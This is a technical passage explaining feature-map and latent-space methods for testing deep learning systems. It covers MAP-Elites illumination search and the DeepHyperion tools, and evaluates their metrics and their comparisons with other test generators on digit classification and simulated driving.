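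In their example, two latent variables with ten sections each give 100 combinations. The researchers took 45 digits, deliberately leaving out 2s and 6s, and these covered 34 combinations. The decoder can turn an uncovered combination into an image, which shows the tester what is missing. Neuron coverage has no equally convenient way to do this for an inactive neuron. Some of the uncovered combinations produced 2s and 6s, and one produced a 0 in a style that the tests didn't include.

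Sections that each hold an equal share of the data can differ in width, unlike DeepHyperion's cells. If a bell-shaped variable is split into ten such sections, the last one contains every value more than about 1.3 standard deviations above the average. If that variable measured boldness, moderately bold and extremely bold digits would fall in the same section, even though the network may fail only on the extremely bold ones.

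The number of combinations also grows quickly. Byun and colleagues used seven latent variables with five or six sections each in their main experiment, which gives 78,125 or 279,936 combinations. Their suites had at most 10,000 tests, so they could cover at most 12.8% or 3.6% of the combinations.

They built each suite by drawing inputs from a large pool in random order and keeping those that raised coverage. On three digit classifiers, about 7.5% of the selected tests failed, compared with 11% of tests chosen at random. On CIFAR-10, the method did about as well as random choice. On three steering networks, between 31% and 65% of the selected tests failed, compared with 16% to 17% of random ones. The steering images came from different driving conditions than the training data, so latent coverage may be most useful when the inputs a system meets in use differ from its training data. Retraining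 on the selected tests helped slightly less, on average, than retraining on tests chosen by neuron-based criteria.

### Unrealistic inputs and too many combinations

An encoder assigns latent variables to any image, including random noise, so meaningless tests could raise coverage. In *Input Distribution Coverage*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) deal with this by first using a detector to remove inputs unlike the training data. They also ignore latent variables that carry no information.

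They illustrate the method on dSprites, a collection of simple shapes in 64 × 64 black-and-white images. They used an autoencoder with six latent variables. Five learned one feature each (horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape), and the sixth did nothing. This is an unusually easy case, because the creators of dSprites generated the images by varying exactly those five features. Dola and colleagues say that for ordinary data, no method can accurately count or identify the features in a latent space. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* also notes that nobody controls which human-understandable feature a latent variable learns.

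Their method borrows t-way testing from ordinary software to avoid counting every full combination. A 2-way suite covers every combination of values for each pair of variables, and a 3-way suite does so for each set of three. With two features of ten sections each, 10 tests can cover every section once, but covering every pairing of sections across the two features takes 100. *CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea to generate tests.

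The reduction in tests is much larger with more variables. One MNIST example has nine latent variables with 20 sections each, or 512 billion full combinations. For 3-way coverage, the suite must include 672,000 combinations of three sections, but each test includes 84 of them, so in principle 8,000 tests could be enough. But the suite could still miss a failure that occurs only when four variables have particular values.

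CIT4DNN can also restrict its tests to the outer regions of the latent space, where inputs are rare in the training data. This partly makes up for the wide end sections. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) rightly objects that a rare input may not be difficult for the network, since the method doesn't use the network's output. Still, Dola and colleagues report that CIT4DNN found 6.5 times as many faults as SINVAD, an earlier generator that also works in latent space. They also report nine times as much coverage, but this is less impressive because CIT4DNN builds its tests to reach full coverage on that measure.

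### Axes taken from a trained network

In *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems*, Zohdinasab (2024) keeps the feature map but replaces the human assessors with a tool called DeepTheia. The tool feeds each image to a trained network, either the one under test or a general image network such as VGG-16, and records the outputs of a late layer. It then uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which these outputs vary most, and makes the top two the axes of the map. Similar images should land in the same or neighbouring cells.

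To measure how well a map separates failures from successes, Zohdinasab uses the impurity of its cells:

impurity = 1 − (share of inputs that fail)² − (share that succeed)²

A cell scores 0 if all its inputs fail or all succeed, and 0.5 if they split evenly. On MNIST, maps of 25 × 25 cells gave these averages:

| Source of the axes | Filled cells | Average impurity |
|---|---|---|
| Boldness and discontinuity | 269 | 0.070 |
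| Boldness and rotation | 289 | 0.031 |
| Rotation and discontinuity | 279 | 0.083 |
| The network under test | 263 | 0.028 |
| A weak network with 88% accuracy | 357 | 0.169 |
| VGG-16 | 346 | 0.052 |

Boldness and rotation did nearly as well as the best learned axes, even though rotation had the weakest correlation with human ratings, so a metric can be useful for finding failures without matching what people see. The poor result for the weak network shows the risk of taking axes from a network that hasn't learned the task well. This is a problem because a network in early development often needs testing most.

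Impurity is flawed because a cell with only one input always scores 0. Zohdinasab found that about 40% of cells had only one input, both with VGG-16 and with the ImageNet network she tested. Since the share was similar for both, the flaw shouldn't affect the comparison between them much, but it makes all the scores look better than they are.

She also asked people whether the cells made sense to them. In 80 completed questionnaires, half about MNIST and half about ImageNet, participants compared four images from one cell with four from cells far apart on the map. They picked the images from one cell as more alike 78.25% of the time for both datasets. This is good evidence that the cells group similar images, but participants didn't have to say what the images had in common, which a developer needs to know to decide what kind of data to collect.

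### Changing one feature at a time

*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, January 2026) introduced Detect, which searches for the features that influence a network instead of starting from a list. It uses StyleGAN, an image generator whose internal settings, called channels, often control one visible property each. For example, one channel might add glasses to a face and another might raise the eyebrows.

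The version they used has 9,088 channels, so Detect first calculates which ones affect the tested network's output most. It then changes these one at a time, generates a new image for each and notes which changes reduce the network's confidence by at least 40%. Detect uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, to check whether the property relevant to the task differs between the images before and after the change. If it doesn't, the network is relying on something it should ignore.

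Chen and colleagues tried this on two networks that detect glasses, ResNet50 and SWAG, which have accuracies of 99.70% and 99.17%. Despite their similar accuracies, 65% of the channels that strongly influenced ResNet50 were relevant to glasses, compared with 41% for SWAG. The irrelevant features that influenced ResNet50 included eyebrow height and clothing, while those that influenced SWAG included lighting and face width.

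The channels don't separate features perfectly. They score 0.75 on a standard measure of separation, better than the 0.54 for the StyleGAN representation used in an earlier tool, but changing the glasses can still alter the eyebrows slightly. Chen and colleagues ignore such side effects when a change clearly affects the relevant feature, so they could miss a case in which the eyebrows, not the glasses, misled the network.

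Detect also needs a good generator for the domain and a vision-language model that can handle the task. The researchers skipped the relevance check for dog breeds because they thought it required expert knowledge. Because Detect changes one channel at a time, it can miss failures that occur only when two features are combined, which a feature map shows well. The two methods would work well together, with testers using Detect to find candidate features and then writing metrics for the promising ones.

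### Missing a feature that matters

Hand-chosen features take the most human effort, but 11 hours of rating is not much work for an important system. The bigger obstacle is defining suitable features at all. Zohdinasab had no hand-made features to compare with her learned ones for ImageNet, because its photographs are too varied. For digits and roads, though, named features are worth the effort, since a developer who sees a cell labelled "bold, broken 5s" knows what to collect more of.

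People do overlook features. None of the three assessors in the pilot proposed rotation, which later formed part of the best hand-made map in Zohdinasab's comparison. People may also notice a feature but fail to measure it, as happened with smoothness. Digits with sharp angles may well confuse the classifier, but none of the maps would show it.

Learning the axes avoids both problems but depends more on the data. If a training set has hardly any 7s with a bar through the stem, an autoencoder is unlikely to use a latent variable for the bar. A detector that removes unfamiliar inputs might also discard barred 7s. A person who has seen barred 7s elsewhere could add the feature by hand.

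*Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks Using Gradient-Based Search* recommends adding tests based on latent space to those that experts design, to find defects the experts might miss. If many inputs in a cell of the map fail and many succeed, the grid may be too coarse, or the map may lack a feature that separates them. Comparing the failures with the successes in that cell is an easy way to look for such a feature.

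## Running an illumination search

Once testers have chosen the features and the grid, they need a program to find inputs for the cells. The program changes existing inputs, measures each new input's features to find its cell, and keeps the best input for each cell. It works by trial and error because a metric such as boldness can only measure an existing image, not generate one with a given value.

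### MAP-Elites

Most testing work of this kind uses MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. One of their examples is a designer who wants the fastest robot for every combination of height and weight.

Ordinary optimisation returns only the best solution overall, or a few of the best. A tester who used it on a digit classifier would get the image that the network misreads most confidently, perhaps with many near-copies. Novelty search ignores performance and rewards solutions only for being different from earlier ones. It would produce a wide variety of digits, but nothing would push them towards failure. MAP-Elites gets variety from the grid and looks for failures separately within each cell:

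```
map = empty
for each starting input x:
    place x
repeat until time runs out:
    pick a filled cell at random
    make a small random change to a copy of its input, giving y
    place y

to place an input:
    run the system on it and measure its features and fitness
    find the cell for those features
    if the cell is empty, or holds an input with higher fitness:
        store the new input there
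    otherwise discard it
```

Fitness here measures how close an input is to causing a failure, and a lower value means it is closer. Mouret and Clune wrote their version of the search for problems where higher fitness is better, so testers reverse the comparison.

The loop resembles the one in coverage-guided fuzzing, with the map as the pool of inputs. But a fuzzer that has reached 100% coverage can't add anything to its pool, whereas MAP-Elites can still improve a full map by replacing inputs with ones that the system handles worse. MAP-Elites also takes little computation, because it only has to look up one cell for each solution, while novelty search has to measure how far each solution is from the others.

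An input competes only with the current occupant of its cell. Without this rule, Mouret and Clune write, borrowing an example from earlier work, butterflies and bacteria would have to compete with bears on speed. Suppose a network often misreads thin 5s but is confident about bold ones. If all inputs competed with each other, the thin 5s would replace every bold one. The map instead keeps the bold 5 that comes closest to being misread, so the tester can see how well the network handles bold digits.

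Each filled cell has the same chance of providing the next parent, the input that the program copies and changes. If the program favoured parents close to failure, it would mostly produce variations of a few inputs. An input far from failing can also be a useful step towards one that fails.

Mouret and Clune found some evidence for such steps when they evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina. Most of the networks on the final map had parents from nearby cells, and none of those sampled had a parent more than halfway across the map. But their lines of descent often passed through many regions. MAP-Elites also found better single networks than an evolutionary algorithm that searched only for the best one. Mouret and Clune call these data preliminary, and designing a network is a different problem from testing one, so the results suggest but don't show that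 the method will work for testing.

The basic loop has hardly changed since. *DéjàQ* (2026) uses it to evolve questions for training a language model.

### An editable model of the input

DeepHyperion, which Zohdinasab and colleagues built on MAP-Elites, changes a model of the input rather than changing pixels directly. This model is a short description from which a program can redraw the whole image or road.

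For digits, a program called Potrace converts each MNIST image to black and white, removes specks and fits a smooth outline around the digit. The outline consists of Bézier curves, each with a start point, an end point and control points that pull the curve towards them. With two control points, the curve is:

B(t) = (1 − t)³P₀ + 3(1 − t)²tP₁ + 3(1 − t)t²P₂ + t³P₃

P₀ and P₃ are the ends, P₁ and P₂ are the control points, and t runs from 0 to 1 along the curve. At the middle, where t is 0.5, each control point has a weight of 3/8. Moving one of them by 0.6 pixels therefore moves the middle of the curve by 0.225 pixels without moving the ends. The outline bends slightly but stays smooth, so the digit still looks like handwriting. DeepHyperion then turns the outline back into a 28 × 28 greyscale image.

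A road is a sequence of ten points, each 25 metres from the one before. Catmull-Rom splines, smooth curves that pass through the points they join, turn the sequence into a centre line. Moving one point shifts the road there and bends the stretches on either side, but leaves the rest unchanged.

The model also limits which failures the search can find. Every road is flat, with two lanes of fixed width and grass on both sides, and the weather is always clear. DeepHyperion can find sharp bends where the car leaves its lane, but it can't find failures that happen in fog because no mutation adds fog.

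Someone has to write the input model, which is practical for pen strokes and roads but not for ordinary photographs. Zohdinasab's DeepTheia instead changes images with a diffusion model, a network trained to generate images by removing noise. Zohdinasab and colleagues point out that learned generators need a representative training set and may be hard to train well for complex problems.

### Choosing varied seeds

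For digits, DeepHyperion draws 900 images of 5s from the MNIST test set and keeps the 800 most spread out on the map as seeds. It starts with a random seed and adds others one at a time, favouring those far from the ones it already has. The distance between two seeds is the number of cells between them on each axis, added together, so seeds at (2, 3) and (5, 1) are 3 + 2 = 5 cells apart.

This selection can't make much difference for digits, since it drops only one seed in nine. It matters more for driving, where the tool generates 40 random roads and keeps 24.

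### Measuring how close an input is to failing

For a digit, fitness is the network's confidence in the right class minus its highest confidence in any other class:

fitness = confidence in the right class − highest other confidence

The right class is the seed's label. A clear 5 might score 0.98 − 0.01 = 0.97. Zero means a tie, and a negative number means the network gave the wrong answer.

For driving, fitness depends on the car's worst moment:

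fitness = lowest value of (w/2 − d) during the drive

Here w is the width of the lane and d is the distance from the car's centre of mass to the centre of the lane. In a lane 4 metres wide, a car that strays at most 1.6 metres from the centre scores 2 − 1.6 = 0.4. If it strays 2.2 metres, it scores −0.2, which is a failure. This standard is lenient because half the car can be outside the lane before the score drops below zero. The score doesn't show whether the car drifted once or at every bend.

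Zohdinasab and colleagues state that both functions should be minimised, but in describing the algorithm they say that one input replaces another if it has "higher fitness". "Higher" can only mean better here, because better inputs have lower values.

### Mutation and constraints

DeepHyperion mutates an input by slightly changing the points in the input's model. It picks the size of the change at random, between 0.01 and 0.6 for digits and between 1 and 6 for roads. If these sizes are in the units of the models' coordinates, a mutation moves part of a digit by a fraction of a pixel or part of a road by a few metres.

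The tool then checks that the new input is valid and differs from its parent. A digit's points must stay inside the 28 × 28 grid. A road must fit inside a fixed-size square, start and end at different points, and never cross itself. If an input fails a check, DeepHyperion keeps mutating until it gets a valid one.

DeepHyperion-CS, the improved version, requires each digit to stay within a Euclidean distance of 2 from its original seed, so that a 5 doesn't gradually turn into something else. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If the distance is measured on pixels with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, a digit would reach the limit after four pixels changed from black to white, since √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2, or after 400 pixels each changed by 0.1.

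This limit would also restrict how far a digit can move on the map. The sum of squares must stay below 4, and raising a black pixel above the boldness metric's threshold of 127 adds about 0.25 to it, so at most 15 black pixels could start to count towards boldness. Grey pixels just below the threshold could cross it while adding much less to the sum.

### One round of the search

Suppose DeepHyperion picks a cell containing a 5, and the network's confidence is 0.55 for "5" and 0.40 for "6". Its fitness is 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15. A mutation stretches the lower curve of the digit, and the confidences change to 0.45 for "5" and 0.50 for "6". The new fitness is 0.45 − 0.50 = −0.05, so the mutation has caused a failure.

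DeepHyperion measures the new image's features to find its cell. What happens next depends on what the cell contains:

| Contents of the cell | What DeepHyperion does |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Stores the new image |
| An image with fitness −0.08 | Discards the new image, because the old one is better |
| An image with fitness 0.10 | Replaces the old image with the new one |

The tool can discard a real failure if it already has a worse one with similar features. The parent keeps its place on the map unless the new image lands in the same cell. The new image would then replace it, because the new image's value of −0.05 is lower than the parent's 0.15.

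In the next round, a mutation might produce a much bolder 5 with a fitness of 0.85. This image is far from failing, but DeepHyperion still stores it if its cell is empty. It can then become the parent of other bold 5s, some of which may be harder for the network to classify.

### Favouring productive parents

Some inputs keep producing useful new ones, while others produce only images that the map has no room for. DeepHyperion-CS keeps track of this with a contribution score:

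contribution score = times a new input from this parent entered the map ÷ times the search selected this parent

An input that the search has never selected gets a score of 1, which makes the tool more likely to select it. If its first mutation fills an empty cell, the score is 1/1 = 1. If the next two mutations fail to enter the map, the score falls to 1/2 and then to 1/3. If the fourth succeeds, it rises to 2/4. Zohdinasab and colleagues say that the score is always above 0, but one of their examples shows that an input whose first mutation fails scores 0/1 = 0.

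DeepHyperion-CS uses the score to choose parents half the time and picks them uniformly at random the other half. When it uses the score, it ranks the inputs and favours those near the top, so an input's chance of selection depends on its rank, not on the score itself. Zohdinasab and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that a fall from 1 to 0.5 halves an input's chance of selection. If every other input has a score below 0.5, the fall doesn't change the ranking.

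The improved version, DeepHyperion-CS, also treats any fitness below −0.1 as −0.1, so a cell doesn't necessarily hold the worst failure found there. For example, if a cell contains a misclassified 5 with a fitness of −0.4 and the search finds another with −0.7, both count as −0.1 and the old image stays.

Zohdinasab and colleagues added the cap because they consider finding failures in different conditions more important than making known ones more extreme. The cap also makes the contribution score more useful, because without it a parent could get a high score by repeatedly producing slightly worse versions of failures the tester already has.

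### A missing term in the ranking formula

DeepHyperion-CS chooses a position in the ranked list with a formula by Darrell Whitley, a computer scientist who published it in 1989. The printed version has lost a term:

printed: position = n × √(b² − 4(b − 1)r) ÷ (2(b − 1))

correct: position = n × (b − √(b² − 4(b − 1)r)) ÷ (2(b − 1))

Here n is the number of inputs in the list, r is a random number between 0 and 1, and b is the rank bias, which controls how strongly the search favours the top of the list. The correct version appears in the open-source database PostgreSQL, whose file *geqo_selection.c* adapts the selection code from Whitley's program, Genitor.

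DeepHyperion-CS uses b = 1.5, which makes the divisor 1. The printed formula then gives positions between 0.5n and 1.5n, 62.5% of which are past the end of the list. The correct formula gives positions from 0 to n. With 200 inputs and r = 0.5, it gives 200 × (1.5 − √1.25) = 76.4, so the search picks position 76.

The order of the list is another problem. Whitley's formula favours low positions, so the best inputs have to come first. Zohdinasab and colleagues instead describe sorting by contribution score in ascending order, which would favour the least productive inputs. Zohdinasab repeats both the formula and the order in her thesis.

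These are probably errors in the write-up, not the program. A program that used the printed formula would constantly try to read list entries that don't exist, and DeepHyperion-CS generally outperformed DeepHyperion in experiments. Anyone rebuilding the tool from the published description should restore the missing b and put the highest scores first.

They should also ignore the statement that a bias close to 1 favours low-ranked inputs. The documentation for *SelectLRSelective* (2025), an R implementation, says that a bias of 1 means uniform random selection.

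At a bias of 1.5, selection by score is three times as likely to choose the top input in the list as the bottom one. But half of all selections ignore the score, so overall the top input is only about 1.7 times as likely to be chosen (1.25 to 0.75). The top half of the list provides about 56% of the parents. The contribution score therefore has only a mild effect on the search, and unproductive inputs are still chosen often.

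### Settings and slow simulations

Zohdinasab and colleagues chose these settings after a few trial runs:

| Setting | Digits, both tools | Driving, DeepHyperion | Driving, DeepHyperion-CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 900 | 40 | 80 |
| Initial population | 800 | 24 | 48 |
| Time | 1 hour | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Mutation size | 0.01 to 0.6 | 1 to 6 | 1 to 6 |

The digit classifier needs only milliseconds per image, but each drive takes minutes to simulate. At two minutes per drive, a ten-hour search could test 300 roads. Even if every road landed in a different cell, the 300 roads would fill less than half of a 25 × 25 map.

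MAP-Elites can need far more tests than this. *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret, 2017) cites a search for ways to control a six-legged robot that took twenty million evaluations. Its method replaces most evaluations with a surrogate model, a fast approximation that predicts a solution's performance from the solutions already tested.

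Their surrogate gives each prediction an uncertainty as well. MAP-Elites runs on the surrogate and fills a map with solutions that are promising, uncertain or both. The method then picks solutions from across this map, evaluates them properly, updates the surrogate and repeats the process. For each solution, it calculates:

usefulness = predicted performance + κ × uncertainty

A larger κ puts more weight on exploring uncertain solutions. A tester looking for low fitness would subtract the uncertainty instead. With κ = 1, a road with a predicted fitness of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.4 scores 0.1, while a road with a predicted fitness of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.1 scores 0.2. The first road is more worthwhile to simulate because its score is lower.

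When Gaier and colleagues used this method to design aerofoils, it found better solutions than plain MAP-Elites in every cell, with several orders of magnitude fewer full evaluations. Driving could be harder to predict, since a small change to a bend may decide whether the car stays in its lane. Surrogates have nonetheless become common in simulation-based testing. Zohdinasab used one in DeepAtash-LR, which searches for driving failures with features the tester specifies. *DreamTest* (2026) uses surrogates to guide several ordinary search algorithms, then measures how many new failures each finds with the same number of real simulations.

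### Signs of a bad run

The number of filled cells normally rises quickly at first and then levels off. Zohdinasab and colleagues record this number throughout the run and measure the area under the resulting curve, which is larger when a tool fills cells sooner. A tester can use the same record to spot a search that has stalled.

A flat curve isn't always a bad sign, since some cells are impossible to fill. But as Mouret and Clune note, a cell may stay empty because the search has failed to find an input that would fill it. Running the search again with different seeds helps tell these cases apart. If three runs each fill about 200 cells and together fill 210, the search has probably found most of what it can reach. If together they fill 400, each run is missing many cells that the search can reach. The runs could still all miss the same cells, since they use the same input model and mutations.

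Filled cells may also cluster around the seeds, possibly because the mutations are too small or a limit on the distance from the seed is too strict. A strict limit prevents the long lines of descent that Mouret and Clune observed, because every descendant must stay close to the same original image. Adding seeds from sparse parts of the map is safer than relaxing the limit, which would let more digits turn into something else.

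Rejected mutations are hard to notice because they never appear on the map. DeepHyperion tries again until it gets a valid input. If the constraints reject 90% of mutations, the tool needs ten attempts on average for every new input. A high rejection rate is likely when a road already fills most of its square, since many changes would push it over the edge or make it cross itself. Checking a road's shape takes far less time than simulating a drive, so these rejections add little to the running time. For digits, redrawing the image may take longer than classifying it, so rejections could use up much of the hour-long search.

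A tester should record the number of attempts to change each parent and set a maximum. Without a maximum, the search could stall while the tool keeps trying to change a digit that has almost reached its distance limit.

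## Reading the map and comparing test generators

An illumination search produces a map, a grid in which some cells are empty, some hold inputs the system handled correctly, and some hold failures. Zohdinasab and colleagues summarize the map in a few numbers, which they also use to compare DeepHyperion with other test generators.

### Filled cells, failing cells and sparseness

A filled cell holds at least one input, and a failing cell, also called a mapped misbehaviour, holds at least one failure. If a search finds a hundred misread 5s with almost the same boldness and tilt, they all fall in one cell and count as one mapped misbehaviour.

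Sparseness measures how far apart the failing cells are. Distances between cells are Manhattan distances, counted in steps along the axes as in DeepHyperion's choice of seeds. For each failing cell, the tester finds the distance to the furthest other failing cell, then averages these distances:

misbehaviour sparseness = sum of each failing cell's greatest distance ÷ number of failing cells

Suppose the failing cells are (1, 1), (1, 4) and (5, 1). The first is 3 steps from the second and 4 from the third, and the second and third are 7 steps apart. The greatest distances from each cell to another failing cell are 4, 7 and 7, so sparseness is their average, 18 ÷ 3 = 6. Coverage sparseness is calculated the same way, but for all filled cells.

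Finding more failures can lower the sparseness score. If the search had missed the failure at (1, 1), sparseness would have been 7 instead of 6. Zohdinasab and colleagues add a second version in their study of DeepHyperion-CS, which averages the distances between all pairs of failing cells. This version gives (3 + 4 + 7) ÷ 3 = 4.7 in this example, but it would also rise to 7 without the failure at (1, 1). Sparseness is therefore only meaningful alongside the number of failing cells.

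### How often each cell fails

Each cell keeps only its worst input, so a cell with one failure in 200 attempts looks the same on the map as a cell where every attempt failed. To tell them apart, Zohdinasab and colleagues use all the inputs that the search generated. A cell's misbehaviour probability is the fraction of the inputs generated for it that caused failures.

This estimate is unreliable for a cell with few inputs, so they also calculate Wilson's confidence interval, a range that allows for the size of the sample. Its lower end is:

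lower bound = (p + z²/2n − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of inputs that failed, n is the number of inputs, and z is 1.96 for the usual 95% confidence. Zohdinasab and colleagues mark a cell as very likely to cause failures if p is above 0.8 and the lower bound is above 0.65:

| Failures | Inputs | Failure rate | Lower bound | Marked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.60 | No, too few inputs |
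| 18 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Yes |
| 75 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.66 | No, rate too low |

Even a cell in which every input fails needs at least eight inputs to qualify.

Several regions of the digit maps passed this test. Thin digits that leaned left were very likely to be misread, and thin, broken digits were also difficult. Bold 5s were difficult when part of the stroke closed into a circle, which made them look like a 6 or a 9.

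The probabilities describe the inputs that the search generated, not those the system will receive in use. The search starts each new input from the worst one in some cell, so it produces more failures than randomly choosing digits with the same features would. A probability of 0.9 for thin, left-leaning 5s doesn't mean that the network misreads 90% of such 5s in real handwriting.

Wilson's formula also assumes that the inputs are independent, but many inputs in a cell may be small variations of the same parent. The formula would count twenty near-copies of one failing digit as twenty separate pieces of evidence. Running the search several times with different seeds helps, but the result also depends on how the runs are combined. Zohdinasab and colleagues average each cell's probability over the runs. If one run generates a single input, which fails, and another generates 20 inputs, of which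 10 fail, the average is 0.75, although only 11 of the 21 inputs failed.

### Searching for the edge of failure

Zohdinasab and colleagues compared DeepHyperion with two existing tools, DLFuzz and DeepJanus. DLFuzz changes the pixels of single images and can't reshape a road, so it could run only on digits. DeepJanus uses the same editable models of digits and roads as DeepHyperion and could run on both tasks.

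*Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) introduced DeepJanus to find the inputs at which a system starts to fail. DeepJanus looks for pairs of similar inputs on either side of the failure boundary, such as two almost identical 5s, only one of which the network reads correctly.

The search gives each pair two scores. One is higher when the two inputs are alike and the pair differs from those already in an archive of good pairs. The other measures how close the pair is to the boundary. Two scores don't give a single ranking, so DeepJanus favours a pair unless another is better on one score and at least as good on the other. If higher is better, a pair scoring 8 and 3 and a pair scoring 6 and 5 can both stay, but a pair scoring 5 and 2 is worse than either on both scores. DeepJanus also replaces some of the weakest pairs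 with new ones to keep the search from getting stuck.

The pairs show how far an input can change before the system fails. Riccio and Tonella found that a poorly trained digit classifier failed on clear 5s that were very close to the originals. A well-trained classifier failed on digits that had changed more and that people also found harder to read. Likewise, a well-trained driving system failed almost only on unrealistic roads that broke the design guidelines for American highways.

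DeepJanus is therefore meant to return a small, varied set of pairs at the boundary. The comparison with DeepHyperion counts failures, which DeepJanus wasn't designed to maximise.

### DeepHyperion's results

The digit classifier was a standard example from the Keras software library, with 99.8% accuracy on the MNIST test set. The driving system used Nvidia's DAVE-2 design. Zohdinasab and colleagues trained it on camera images from the BeamNG simulator, recorded while the simulator's autopilot drove on 30 random roads at up to 15 miles per hour. They labeled each image with the best steering angle, which the autopilot can calculate from the exact shape of the road.

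They ran each tool on digits in 30 one-hour runs and on driving in 10 ten-hour runs. They then placed every tool's inputs on maps with up to 25 cells per axis and the same range of feature values.

DeepHyperion found more than 100 failing cells on each of the three digit maps. On the map of boldness and rotation, it found over 250 more than the next best tool. On each of five driving maps, it found an average of at least 10.5 failing cells. Its best driving result was 53.4 failing cells on the map of lateral position and steering variation, compared with about 5 for DeepJanus. All of these differences were large and statistically significant.

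DeepHyperion's failures were also further apart than those of the other tools in almost every comparison, even though DeepJanus explicitly rewards pairs for being different and DeepHyperion gets variety only from its grid. The exception was the driving map of lateral position and number of turns, where the difference in sparseness was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

Zohdinasab and colleagues also counted every failure, regardless of its cell:

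| Task and tool | Map axes | Average failures per run |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, DeepHyperion | Boldness and rotation | 7,292 |
| Digits, DeepHyperion | Boldness and discontinuity | 2,658 |
| Digits, DeepHyperion | Rotation and discontinuity | 1,163 |
| Digits, DLFuzz | none | 111 |
| Digits, DeepJanus | none | 43 |
| Driving, DeepHyperion | Lateral position and turns | 213 |
| Driving, DeepHyperion | Lateral position and steering | 183 |
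| Driving, DeepHyperion | Lateral position and tightest bend | 161 |
| Driving, DeepHyperion | Turns and tightest bend | 143 |
| Driving, DeepHyperion | Turns and steering | 140 |
| Driving, DeepJanus | none | 5.2 |

On digits, the same tool found six times as many failures in the same network when the map's axes were boldness and rotation as when they were rotation and discontinuity. A tester who has time for several runs should therefore try several pairs of features.

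The gap between the tools is probably smaller than the gap between their totals. A map of 25 × 25 cells holds at most 625 inputs, so DeepHyperion's 7,292 failures must include many that aren't on its final map. DeepJanus's 5.2 failures in driving almost equal its number of failing cells, so they are probably only the ones it returned at the end. If so, the table compares all the failures DeepHyperion generated with only those DeepJanus kept.

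### DeepHyperion-CS and the recount

Zohdinasab and colleagues dealt with part of this problem when they tested DeepHyperion-CS, the version that favours productive parents. They counted the failing cells of DeepJanus and DLFuzz twice, first using only the inputs each tool returned and then using every input it generated. The two counts are the same for DeepHyperion and DeepHyperion-CS because both tools consider every generated input for a place on the map.

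Zohdinasab and colleagues also added AsFault to the driving comparison. According to *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2021), AsFault uses a genetic algorithm to refine virtual roads until the car drives out of its lane, and reports how often and on which stretch of road this happens. AsFault's roads are longer than those of the other tools, so the team cut them into segments and placed each segment on the map separately. One AsFault road could therefore fill several cells, but it also took longer to simulate.

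On digits, the illumination tools still found significantly more failing cells than DeepJanus and DLFuzz after the recount. DeepHyperion-CS found over 200 on each map. DeepHyperion filled as many as eight times the number of digit cells that the other tools did in the first study, but the lead was at most threefold in the second.

The recount mattered more in driving, where including all of DeepJanus's generated inputs brought it about level with DeepHyperion-CS in failing cells on two of the three maps. DeepHyperion-CS was clearly ahead only on the map of lateral position and number of turns, where it averaged more than 20 failing cells. AsFault found almost no failures, but Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that it may be better suited to higher speeds and longer roads, so this result is weak evidence of how good it is in general.

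DeepHyperion-CS found significantly more failing cells than DeepHyperion for five of the six pairs of features, all except steering variation and road curvature. The largest gain on digits was for rotation and discontinuity, where it found over 100 more failing cells. DeepHyperion had missed a large region of digits with rotation values below −60, and DeepHyperion-CS found many failures there.

It also found failing cells faster. On the same map, the area under its curve of failing cells over time was 65% larger than the second-best tool's. Both versions overtook DeepJanus and DLFuzz within three minutes on every digit map. DeepHyperion-CS was still finding new cells at the end of the hour, though more slowly, so a longer search would have found more.

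The evidence for the improvement is stronger for digits than for driving. Zohdinasab and colleagues ran each digit experiment 30 times. They ran each driving experiment at least 10 times, then added runs, up to 20, until the difference between DeepHyperion and DeepHyperion-CS was statistically significant or they had enough data to expect to detect a difference. Checking repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result raises the chance of a false positive above the usual 5%, which affects two of the five gains.

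### How fair the comparison is

DeepHyperion searches for failures in as many cells as possible, and the main score is the number of cells with failures. DLFuzz and DeepJanus search without information about the map's features. A high score for DeepHyperion therefore shows that it works as designed, but not that it finds more faults. Zohdinasab and colleagues acknowledge that the other tools have a different purpose, and offer the recount in response. The recount addresses the objection that those tools discard useful inputs, but the tools still weren't searching along the map's axes.

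A more independent test would be to run DeepHyperion on one pair of features and score it on others, or to group the failures by likely cause, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues did. For example, if a search by boldness and rotation also found failures across a wide range of discontinuity, the variety of those failures would be less likely to be an artifact of the scoring.

The size of the grid can even change which tool wins. Suppose a feature runs from 0 to 100. One tool finds 100 failures evenly spaced between 50 and 60, and another finds ten failures spread over the whole range, at 5, 15, 25 and so on:

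| Width of each cell | First tool's failing cells | Second tool's failing cells |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 |

Zohdinasab and colleagues answer this objection with the table of total failures, which they take as confirmation that the size of the map didn't bias their results. The totals don't depend on how finely the final map is divided, so DeepHyperion's lead isn't only a product of the grid. But the totals don't measure variety, and DeepHyperion's totals may include a kind of input that the other tools' totals leave out. Repeating the count of failing cells with 10, 25 and 50 cells per axis would have answered the objection more directly.

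The published digit results all start from images of the digit 5. Zohdinasab and colleagues state that other digits gave similar results, which they omitted for lack of space. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but a 5 is a convenient choice because a small change to its stroke can make it resemble a 6, a 9 or a 3. It would be useful to know how large the lead is for a 1.

The driving maps have a more serious problem because lateral position overlaps with the fitness function. A search that tries to fill cells at every lateral position will push the car towards the edge of the lane, so the axis guides the search towards failures. DeepHyperion's three highest driving totals all came from maps with this axis.

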